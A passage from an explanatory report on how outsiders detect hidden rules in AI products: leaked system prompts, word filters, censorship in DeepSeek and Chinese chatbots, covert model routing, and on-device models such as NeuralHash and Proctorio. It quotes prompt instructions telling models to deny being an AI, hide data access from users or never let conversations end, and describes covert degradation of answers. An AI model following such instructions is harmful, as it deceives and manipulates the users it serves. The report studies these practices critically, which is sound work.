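To find duplicates, Patsakis and colleagues compared pairs of texts from the same company. They divided the number of five-word sequences the two texts shared by the number of distinct sequences across both, and treated a result of 0.85 or more as a sign of duplication. They made an exception when file names showed different models, because Anthropic's prompts for two models on the same day can score as high as 0.97. They found 29 groups of duplicates covering 66 files, which left 370 distinct documents. The other 341 files had no duplicate in another collection, so most of these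 prompts have no second copy to check against.

A simple program then split the prompts into paragraph-like blocks and sorted each into one of eight categories by its vocabulary. Text about tools and procedures made up 58% of the words, formatting and style 12.4%, and safety policy only 5.4%. The most emphatic language was also mostly practical. Patsakis and colleagues counted 4,725 lines with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", of which 639 concerned tool use and 56 harmful content.

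The reliability of these figures depends on the program, which Patsakis and colleagues tested on 48 blocks, six from each category. It sorted 35 correctly, or 73%. For tools and safety, the two categories that matter most here, it sorted four of the six blocks correctly in each, but six blocks are too few to give a reliable error rate. The test was also scored automatically, with no independent human check. The program assigns each block to a single category, so a safety warning in the middle of a paragraph about file editing counts as text about tools. Patsakis and colleagues describe all their magnitudes as "directional", and a gap as large as 58% to 5.4% would probably remain even if the program had misclassified many blocks.

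Some prompts contain wording that the company using them did not write. The developers of RooCode, a coding assistant, built it from the open-source program Cline, and more than half of the five-word sequences in RooCode's prompt also appear in Cline's. The figure is 50% for a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, and the sentence that introduces the assistant is identical apart from the name. A critic who finds an objectionable line in a prompt should therefore check whether the company wrote it or inherited it.

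### Five Claude prompts against their originals

Patsakis and colleagues compared extracted texts with Anthropic's official prompts for five Claude models. They measured containment, the share of one text's five-word sequences that appear word for word in another.

Suppose a shop publishes the instruction "Always tell customers the price before they order." It contains four sequences of five words, from "Always tell customers the price" to "the price before they order". A researcher extracts this version: "Always tell customers the price before they pay. Never mention the cheaper kettle." Three of the four published sequences appear in it, so containment is 75%. Small differences in wording can lower this figure a great deal. If the extracted text had "cost" instead of "price", containment would fall to zero, because "price" is in all four sequences.

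| Claude model | Words in official prompt | Words in extracted prompt | Containment of official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

In four of the five pairs, most of the official text appears word for word in the extracted file. This is good evidence that those files contain real material from Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the roughly 17,000 extra words in the average file are genuine. In the shop example, containment is 75% whether the sentence about the kettle is genuine, invented by the model or added by a prankster. Anyone could paste an official prompt into a file, add a page of fiction and score 100%. An accurate copy of the known part makes it more likely that the rest came from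 the same source, but the Notion prompts mixed exact and invented text.

There are independent reasons to expect the extracted prompts to contain text that the official ones lack. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noted that the official texts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. Text about tools makes up 57.2% of the extracted files, against 17.1% of the official ones. The extra material is therefore of the expected kind, though this doesn't verify any particular sentence of it.

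The 38% for Sonnet 4.6 could result from a poor extraction, or from comparing prompts of different versions or dates. Mismatched dates are a common problem. Anthropic's official prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists Opus 5.5 among the available models, so the company has presumably edited it since Opus 5 came out, and a perfect copy from launch day would no longer match. Collections of extracted prompts are even less reliable as a history of changes. Anthropic's official Sonnet prompts changed by an average of 1,319 words between releases, counting additions and deletions. The average was 15,049 in a series of extracted Claude prompts covering a similar period. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the larger figure to instability in the collections and warn against treating it as a record of what Anthropic changed.

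The comparison also produced a result that could be mistaken for hypocrisy. Safety policy makes up an average of 34.5% of the official prompts but only 8.9% of the extracted ones, as if Anthropic displayed its safety rules in public and ran the product on something else. Multiplying the shares by the average lengths gives a different picture:

- official prompts: 34.5% of 3,080 words is about 1,060 words on safety;
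- extracted prompts: 8.9% of 20,215 words is about 1,800 words on safety.

The extracted prompts contain about 70% more text on safety than the published ones. Safety makes up a smaller share of the extracted prompts only because they contain far more text about tools, roughly 11,560 words compared with 530. These are rough estimates, because they come from multiplying averages and rely on a classifier that labeled four of six safety blocks correctly. Still, they don't support the idea that Anthropic's working prompts have fewer safety rules than its published ones.

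### An audit from the user's side

The AISPA audit by Lin and colleagues, published in July 2026, examined whether each instruction in the extracted prompts protects users or works against them. Three of its six collections were also among the four that Patsakis and colleagues used, so the two studies can't serve as independent checks on whether the prompts are authentic.

The audit covers eight dimensions, each tied to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. An instruction scores +1 on a dimension if it protects users and -1 if it works against them. For example, "NEVER lie or make things up" scores +1 for truthfulness, and "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" scores -1 for openness. The auditors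 left out what they call core logic, the instructions a product needs to work.

A Claude model proposed the first set of scores, and six trained annotators accepted, rejected or added to them. Three experts then reviewed the remaining scores, and a -1 stood only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues chose this stricter rule because a wrong -1 could unfairly damage a product's reputation. As a result, they probably undercounted harmful instructions.

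Lin and colleagues give the size of their audit as 3,249 instructions, but their detailed results cover 1,818 distinct passages. Since one passage can score on several dimensions, these produced 2,420 scores, 2,346 positive and 74 negative. Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had at least one for each of the eight dimensions. Thirty-four products (38.6%, which Lin and colleagues round to 40%) had at least one instruction that worked against users. Instructions on truthfulness and on respect for users' choices each appeared in over 90% of products, while those on privacy and on unsafe requests each appeared in only about 60%. A missing instruction doesn't show that a product is unsafe, since the developer may have dealt with the matter in training or with a separate filter.

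Lin and colleagues also found that prompts had become more protective, with the average number of protective instructions rising from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in 2025. But the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. Length also complicates the ranking of companies. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product and 0.1 harmful ones, but its prompts are long and one of its own models proposed the scores. Human reviewers checked those scores, but having another company's model propose scores too would have made the ranking more convincing.

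The experts could not agree that 29 passages from 15 products were harmful, but did not want to call them harmless, so they put them in a separate "gray area" and left them out of the main results. Some encouraged the model to pass for human, or let users switch off its default behaviour. Others loosened the rules on political or sexual content, and several seemed designed to make users emotionally attached, including the order "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." It is debatable whether that last instruction belongs in the gray area, since it is hard to see how a lonely user benefits from it. If all these passages counted as harmful, the share of products with a harmful instruction would be between 39% and 56%, depending on how many of the 15 were already among the 34 counted as having one.

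Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. Collections of extracted prompts favour products with technically minded users and weak protection against extraction, so a well-guarded prompt may not appear at all. The 88 products also include several generations of the same chatbot, which is why the 37 general-purpose chatbots share only 13 names. Another 25 are coding assistants. The list has no shop assistants, bank helplines or other chatbots from business websites, where the interests of seller and customer are especially likely to conflict. The 40% figure therefore applies to a set of well-known products whose prompts became public, and can't be used as an estimate for AI products in general.

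### Configuration files or evidence of interests

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that extracted prompts are mainly technical settings and should not be read as confessions of a company's values. Lin and colleagues treat them as evidence of whether a product serves its users. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different methods. Patsakis and colleagues counted words, most of which were about tools. Lin and colleagues classified most text of that kind as core logic, excluded it, and looked for individual sentences.

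The number of words is a poor guide to whose interests a prompt serves. The chat assistant prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied average 5,630 words. If the kettle shop's prompt were that long, a 20-word instruction to hide the cheaper kettles would make up less than 0.4% of it, and the classifier would probably count the instruction as text about tools if it appeared in a paragraph about searching the catalogue. Patsakis and colleagues accept that one sentence can carry "decisive policy weight". A configuration file can serve someone's interests as well as any other document can, and the default settings in ordinary software often do.

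But a technical explanation fits some of the instructions that Lin and colleagues marked as harmful. One told a coding assistant that if it saw no output from a command, it should "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed". This is risky, but it looks like an engineer's workaround for an unreliable connection. More products were at fault on respect for users' choices than on any other dimension (18.2%), largely because coding assistants and autonomous agents had instructions to act without asking for confirmation. Some people choose those products because they want fewer interruptions. However, Lin and colleagues also found an instruction that the model "must never share that a user's information is being accessed", which no technical problem explains. It helps the company make its product seem personal while hiding from customers how it does so.

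The two readings also require different standards of proof. The finding that most of the text concerns tools would hardly change if a few of the 407 prompts contained invented sentences. But the finding about users' interests depends on 74 negative scores across 34 products, about two per product, so a single invented sentence could misclassify a company. For 38 of the 88 prompts, there was no second source to check against.

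## What outsiders found about word filters, censorship and model switching

A model can't repeat a blocklist or a routing rule the way it repeats a system prompt, because the rule runs in separate software. If a user asks a chatbot whether a filter is cutting off its answers, the reply is at best a guess. Outsiders have to look for the rule in the product's code or data, or infer it from how the product behaves.

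A refusal is hard to interpret because it can come from the model's training, an instruction or a filter. Researchers can put the same request to the same model through another company's service. If it answers there, training is probably not the cause, but the first product's prompt or filter could be. Repeating the request can also help, because a model following an instruction usually words its refusal a little differently each time, while a filter tends to return an identical notice or an error, sometimes after half the answer has appeared. These signs are not conclusive, because a company can word a filter's notice to sound like the model.

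These comparisons are easiest when a developer has released the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the developer's app. For models with private weights, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between trained behaviour and filtering outside the model "empirically opaque".

### Copilot's list of 1,170 words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 blocked words in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot offered nothing if a listed word appeared in the programmer's text or in its own suggestion. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that a mathematical function produces from text, so the list was unreadable until Dolan-Gavitt worked out what the codes stood for. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist",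 "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms.

The list came from the product's own software, but it doesn't include the reasons for its entries. Dolan-Gavitt thought some were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users, and he doubted that regulation was behind them. He called the method "not a very sophisticated approach". His view of GitHub's motives is a plausible guess.

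By December 2022, GitHub had acknowledged in its public FAQ that Copilot had filters to block offensive language and to avoid making suggestions "in sensitive contexts", and said it was still improving them. A programmer whose suggestions stopped halfway through a list of countries would not have learned why from this general description. In a later forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user reported the behaviour as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another, who worked in fashion, said that categories such as age and gender were integral to the job. The users blamed hard-coded words, which fits the 2021 finding, but their reports don't show that GitHub was still using the same list.

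### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot ended the conversation with an error when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". A reporter running tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024) linked to a report that listed six such names and noted that OpenAI's API was unaffected.

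The API still produced the names, which is the best evidence of where the block was. If OpenAI had trained its models not to produce them, businesses using those models through the API would probably have had the same trouble. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt could have affected only the app, but a model that follows an instruction normally finishes its sentence. An abrupt error in the middle of an answer looks much more like separate software stopping the output.

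OpenAI then confirmed that there was a filter, telling The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to ZME Science. It also said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, in a statement that Mind Matters quotes from TechCrunch. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that OpenAI had fixed "David Mayer" but several other names still caused the error, and that the company had not explained why.

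Outsiders established that the filter exists, but not why each name is on it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained after ChatGPT made up lurid claims about him, and Willison notes that many of the others had also complained of defamation. Guido Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Complaints or privacy requests would explain these entries, but OpenAI did not say who had asked for what. The most popular theory about "David Mayer" was that the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he told The Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed or had any contact with ChatGPT. A filter that matches only a name also affects everyone else who has that name.

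### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's app refused to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The company had published R1's weights, so outsiders could check whether the censorship disappeared when they ran the model themselves.

An early test by Fortune (2025) suggested that most of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 came from outside the model. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so Fortune ran a distilled version, a smaller model from another company that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It refused to say whether China's president, Xi Jinping, had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Because the distilled model's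 weights were not R1's, the test couldn't show whether R1 itself had learned to censor.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1 model outside DeepSeek's app. They drew up 96 sensitive topics using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as harmful, because R1 might refuse it for safety reasons rather than political ones. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. In 97.3% of these, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the others it refused to answer.

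That collection contains only questions that had triggered censorship, so it can't show how often R1 censors. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each topic. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% on 86 topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, a famine-era campaign. DeepSeek's filters could not have caused this, so R1 must have learned the behaviour in training.

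The same 10,030 questions help explain Fortune's result. The six distilled models censored at most 0.3% of them. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13%, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from a later stage of its development. The comparison exaggerates the difference because R1 had already failed these questions, but R1 censored the new questions at such high rates that selection can't account for most of the difference.

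The weights don't show who decided on the censorship or how. DeepSeek has not published the training examples that would settle the matter, and Naseh and colleagues say only that design choices during training were the likely cause. They also found that very few examples would have been enough. After they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. A company could write such examples on purpose or pick them up from an already censored source.

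Another audit, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found a less obvious kind of suppression, in which R1 reasoned about a subject but left part of it out of the answer. For nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did. Some of that gap may not be suppression, because reasoning is often longer than the answer and tends to restate the question. The audit attributes the omissions to "internal filtering mechanisms or alignment constraints", which leaves open whether a filter or training was responsible.

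### The filters around Chinese chatbots

The most detailed evidence on the other layer comes from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They studied chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to choose 80 questions, and in March 2025 they asked every chatbot each question five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They then compared the data each service sent to their computer with the text on the screen.

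What the service sent sometimes differed from what the screen showed. When researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the service sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing a warning about inappropriate content. Separate software had withdrawn the model's answer. In DeepSeek and Qwen, withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones.

| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share |
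|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

These figures cover only blocking by filters, as Ablove and colleagues left trained refusals out of the study. Doubao's low number therefore doesn't show that it is the most open of the five, because its model may have declined many questions itself. The researchers also chose questions to provoke censorship, so the shares don't apply to everyday use.

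Some filters blocked a question before the model answered, and in four of the five chatbots they did this in all five runs. Filters on answers were far less consistent. Of the questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only about 8% had it blocked every time, probably because a model words its answer differently on each attempt and only some versions contain what the filter is set to catch. A journalist who asks once and gets a full reply therefore can't conclude that the subject is uncensored.

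The motive is clearer here than in most cases, because Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values". Ablove and colleagues argue that training is too unreliable to satisfy such a legal duty, which gives companies a reason to add filters. But they could observe only where the blocking happened, not the full rules behind it, and their data don't show which subjects the authorities specified and which companies added out of caution. They repeated some tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan with similar results, but what users in mainland China see can still only be inferred.

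Tests from 2026 show that whether a model answers can still depend on how the request reaches it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions about company documents as "high risk". The researchers sent identical requests to Moonshot through an intermediary, and Kimi K2.6 answered them all. A passing mention of a Chinese political leader in the documents usually triggered the Chinese models' refusals. Such refusals were rare, and only 18 remained in the final data from 23,736 attempts on eight models from Chinese providers. But an analyst could get one without asking anything political.

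A newer model, Kimi K3, appears to have both layers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures how models handle requests involving political claims, found that K3 complied 64 percentage points less often when the claims were critical of China than when they were harmless. Moonshot's filter rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical requests (27.5%) with an error, so it can explain less than half of the drop. K3's training probably accounts for much of the rest, though a hidden instruction could have a similar effect.

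### The switch that ChatGPT users noticed

Model switching can be harder to notice than a blocked answer, because a reply from a different model can look normal. In September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, a model many of them were attached to, began to suspect that another model was replying. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a post on X on 27 September presented data from the app in which some messages went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the screen still displayed "GPT‑4o" after the switch.

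Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI had started testing "a new safety routing system" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system could pass individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

OpenAI had announced part of this on 2 September, in a post about routing conversations that showed signs of "acute distress". But The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description covered much more than that. OpenAI had also not warned subscribers in the post that the app would switch models without notifying them, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the system off. OpenAI had a sensible reason to give a distressed person a more careful model, but it is harder to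 see why the app couldn't display that model's name.

Turley confirmed the switching in his reply but did not mention "gpt-5-chat-safety", which could be a separately trained model or GPT-5 with different instructions. Outsiders also had to guess which messages triggered the switch, because examples can suggest a rule without showing its limits. Some subscribers accused OpenAI of secretly giving them inferior models, but the label in the data shows only that a different model replied.

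### Fable 5 and its announced fallback

Anthropic disclosed a similar arrangement when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so nobody had to study the app's data to discover the switch. *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers check requests for subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests in those areas go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Heloir Yan notes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the Claude apps tell the user when this happens.

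The launch documents also described a restriction that users would not see. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with a model. If someone asked for help building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still respond, but Anthropic would make it less effective, using safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". The excerpt in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists possible methods, including changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran.

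Outsiders would have found this restriction much harder to detect than ChatGPT's switch, because no second model's name would appear in the data and a poor answer from a restricted model looks like an ordinary mistake. The system card was good evidence that Anthropic had built the restriction, but researchers could not use it to determine whether their own work had been affected.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers objected fiercely to the limits, with one accusation of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down within days. It told Fortune (2026) that the affected requests would also "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", and admitted that it had "made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026).

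Users can count the notices to see how often the classifiers interrupt them, but can't tell from them how often the interruptions were justified. Anthropic has since said that a newer classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users also still have to trust Anthropic that every restriction now produces a notice, because the notices themselves can't confirm it.

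## What was found inside apps, cars and devices

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can open the software that filters or reroutes their chatbots' messages, because it runs on the companies' servers. But when part of a product runs on the user's phone, laptop or car, outsiders can examine that part directly. If it contains a model, they can run the model on thousands of test pictures without interference from the developer's filters. Websites also expose some of their workings, because a visitor's browser downloads all the code for the pages it displays. Harris (2026) points this out in *Post-incident review*, a response by the identity-checking company Persona to outsiders who had studied its code.

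These findings are also easier to reproduce than tests of a chatbot. Two people who install the same version of an app usually receive the same files, and an image model normally gives the same output for the same picture. A sceptic who keeps an old version can check a claim years later, even if the company has since changed the software. If the developer has encrypted the files, however, US law restricts bypassing the encryption.

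An app's files still leave a lot out. They may contain a feature that the developer has switched off for everyone, or show that the app calculates something about a user but not what the company's servers do with the result.

### Apple's image-matching model

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. A model called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit number, or hash, that should stay the same if someone resized or slightly cropped the picture. The phone would compare this hash with those of known abuse images supplied by child-protection organisations. If an account had more than 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the pictures and, if they confirmed the matches, report the user to the police.

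Apple had not yet launched its system for detecting abuse images, but its phones already contained NeuralHash. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that on 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy taken from iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system. Within hours someone else had made a collision, two plainly different pictures with the same hash. The worry was that an attacker could send someone harmless-looking pictures that the system would mistake for abuse images.

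Apple told Vice that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. It also said it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret and had invited security researchers to check it in its documentation. A doctored picture would still have to get past a second, secret algorithm on Apple's servers and then a human reviewer. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concluded that the discovery "doesn't really change the situation", which seems fair, since Apple had designed the later checks to catch such pictures. It would have been more worrying if ordinary photos often collided without tampering.

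With a copy of the model, outsiders could also test how often NeuralHash gave different pictures the same hash. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer describes running it on 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a public collection for training and testing image software. Apart from duplicates and edited copies, he found two colliding pairs, one matching a nail with a ski and the other a hatchet with a worm. He judged this error rate plausibly similar to the one Apple had reported from its own tests. The set contains about a trillion pairs (Dwyer's figure of two trillion counts each pair twice), so the rate was roughly one collision per 500 billion pairs.

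NeuralHash did much worse on faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the model from an iPhone running the later iOS 16.2 and tested it on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They found 12 collisions between different pictures, or about one for every 1.7 billion pairs, which is some 300 times the rate Dwyer found. Heavy blurring increased the collisions to 270, while an equally large set of pictures without people produced none. The model also failed to give matching hashes to about two thirds of the near-identical photographs in the collection. Apple's design accepted close matches as well as exact ones, which would have reduced these misses but produced more false matches.

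Neither test measures how likely a false accusation would have been. Both compared pictures within one collection rather than with the hashes of abuse images, and no one at Apple would have looked until a user had more than 30 matches. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results are unusually well supported for outside research, because Apple told them it had reproduced every one.

Apple postponed the plan in early September 2021, about two weeks after the first collision. Critics had been attacking it since the announcement, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the technology could lead to "broader abuses" (Fortune, 2021). Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, saying in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data".

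Apple gave its fullest explanation for cancelling photo scanning in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reproduced in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. The company wrote that it could not practically scan photos without endangering its users' security and privacy, and that people could not be sure the same tool was not looking for political activity. It added that scanning systems are "not foolproof", but gave examples from other platforms and did not mention the NeuralHash collisions. The extraction of NeuralHash came before the cancellation and may have added to the pressure on Apple, but there is no good evidence that it caused the decision. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and the company has not disclosed what it is for.

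### Face detection in Proctorio's exam software

Proctorio sells software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and checks that their faces are in view. If it fails to detect a face that is there, a student who has done nothing wrong may come under suspicion. The company had said it knew of "fewer than five" cases in which race caused problems with face recognition. Lucy Satheesan, a student researcher, had heard enough complaints to doubt this, and in 2021 she examined the browser extension that students have to install.

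Satheesan found that Proctorio's face detection files had the same names as files in OpenCV, a free library of image software. Matching names are only a clue, since a company can keep a file's name and change its contents. Hypertext (2021) reports that she therefore showed the news site Motherboard that Proctorio's face detection and OpenCV's models gave identical results on the same set of faces. She could then test the public models instead of taking thousands of mock exams.

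A researcher ran Proctorio's face-detection algorithms on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race. The algorithms failed to detect a face in 57% of the images labelled as including Black faces, according to Motherboard's report *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. They did better on other groups, but still well below the best software. In one photograph of two women in almost the same pose, they detected the white woman and missed the Black woman.

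Proctorio, which had sued a different critic the year before, rejects the research. It argues that FairFace is unsuitable for testing its product and that its own auditors "found no measurable bias". The first objection is partly right. A student facing a webcam is easier to detect than a stranger in a casual snapshot, so the 57% can't be used as an estimate of how many Black students the software fails to detect. But harder photographs would make the software miss more faces of every race. They would explain the gap between groups only if the photographs of Black people were harder for some other reason, such as worse lighting. Repeating Satheesan's test with webcam pictures would be a good way to settle this, and OpenCV's models are free.

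Satheesan gave students who had complained a measurement they could cite, and she disclosed enough of her method for Proctorio to dispute the details. In its reply, Proctorio defended the product and announced no correction.

### What Instagram and TikTok calculate from a picture

Researchers can tell when a detector like Proctorio's fails because it has one obvious job, but the purpose of the models inside social media apps is less clear. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, recovered image-analysis models that the Instagram and TikTok apps run on the phone, and tested whether the models worked equally well for different demographic groups. TikTok's model estimates a person's age and gives a score labelled "boy_prob", which is close to 1 if the model classifies the person as male and close to 0 if female. Instagram's model scores a single picture for more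 than 500 concepts, such as "beard" or "jewelry".

West and colleagues found differences between demographic groups in both apps. *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone*, a summary from their university, UW–Madison, warns that such mistakes could affect age checks. An age model may let a child through by guessing too high or lock out an adult by guessing too low.

Slides from a 2025 lecture by West list concepts that Instagram's model associated with particular groups. White men were linked to "businesssuit" and "aviation", white women to "diningroom", and Black women to "video_game". West presents these as spurious correlations, meaning links between things that are not really related. This is convincing for dining rooms, but the list for white women also includes "blond", which may be a correct description of their hair. Even an accurate model would link white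 men to suits if many of the white men in the test photographs wore them.

In the summer of 2024, the same laboratory interviewed 21 American adults who use the apps and let them try both models on their own faces (West, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2025, *Impressively Scary*). Participants had expected the companies to analyse what they chose to provide, such as posts and likes. They did not know what the models produced or when the apps used them. They objected to TikTok analysing images from the camera without telling them, which they said felt non-consensual. Instagram's long list mostly confused them, because they could not see why the app would need it.

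The interviewers didn't know what the outputs were for either, and told participants so. A recovered model shows that an app can estimate someone's age from a camera image, but not whether the company stores that estimate, uses it to choose advertisements or discards it immediately. The scores are personal information too, even if the picture never leaves the phone.

In a follow-up survey two weeks after the last interview, eight of the 17 respondents said they had changed their behaviour. Seeing the models probably caused this, since the survey asked about changes since the interview. But the group was small and recruited through one university's mailing list, and people who have just spent an hour discussing privacy may overstate how much they have changed. The effect was on the users, not on the companies whose models they had been using.

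### Persona's list of 269 checks

The difference between what software can do and what a company does with it caused a much bigger dispute in 2026. Persona checks ages and identities for other businesses, including OpenAI and, at the time, the chat service Discord. On 16 February three researchers known as vmfunc, MDLcsgo and DziurwaF reported that a Persona test site had exposed a readable version of the code for its customer dashboard, in nearly 2,500 files. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers described 269 distinct checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and screening for "politically exposed persons", a term in financial regulation for people who hold public office or are close to someone who does.

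Persona shut the site down within half an hour of its security team learning about the post. Harris, the company's director of security, accepted the core finding but disputed some of the descriptions. Press coverage had said the code was on a US government-authorised system. Harris wrote that it was on a separate test system that had not gone through the government's security assessment and held no customer data. The vmfunc account later called this a meaningful distinction. Harris also said that the files made Persona's public code easier to read but revealed nothing a visitor's browser did not already have.

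The dispute that mattered most to the public was over who undergoes the 269 checks. In one email, vmfunc wrote as though every user's selfie went through all of them. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the code covered every feature the company offers and that each customer turns on only some. He said the service Persona ran for OpenAI compared a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and contained no code for processing faces. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026), which reproduces the emails, vmfunc calls this explanation plausible but impossible to verify from outside. Persona later told the security company Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

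The publication also harmed people who had made none of the decisions. The original post listed employees whose names appeared in code comments. Song wrote that some were interns or recent graduates and that they were receiving violent threats, partly because readers had connected the test site's codename, "onyx", with a surveillance product of the same name used by US immigration authorities. Persona said an engineer had named the site after a Pokémon, and the researchers had reported from the start that they found no reference to the surveillance product in the code. The researchers removed the employees' names. They also published a signed statement from Song without the emails that explained it. vmfunc later admitted that this was a mistake because it fed further conspiracy theories.

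The best evidence on Song's claims came in June, when Persona had the security firm Trail of Bits review its source code. Song (2026) writes in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* that the reviewers spent three engineering weeks and found nothing that contradicted the claims he had asked them to assess. They confirmed that customers choose which checks to use and found no facial processing in the watchlist service. They also found that the service can match on a person's address, which Song had not mentioned in February.

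These reviewers could read the server code, which vmfunc and the others never had, so their findings are much stronger evidence than the chief executive's emails. But Persona chose the claims they checked and withheld its customers' data. Song also concedes that a company determined to hide something could do so outside the code. An outsider who wants to know what happened to a particular selfie still has to trust Persona and the business that requested the check.

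The exposure directly caused Persona to close the site and ban such readable files from all its public systems, and Harris credits the researchers with prompting the improvements. It very likely led to the code review too, since Trail of Bits tested claims Song had made when answering the allegations. Discord ended its trial of Persona in the week after the post. The code gave Discord another reason to leave, but it may have left anyway. *Fury over Discord’s age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK* reports that users were already furious about the age checks and that their anger led researchers to investigate.

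### A hidden setting in Tesla's Autopilot

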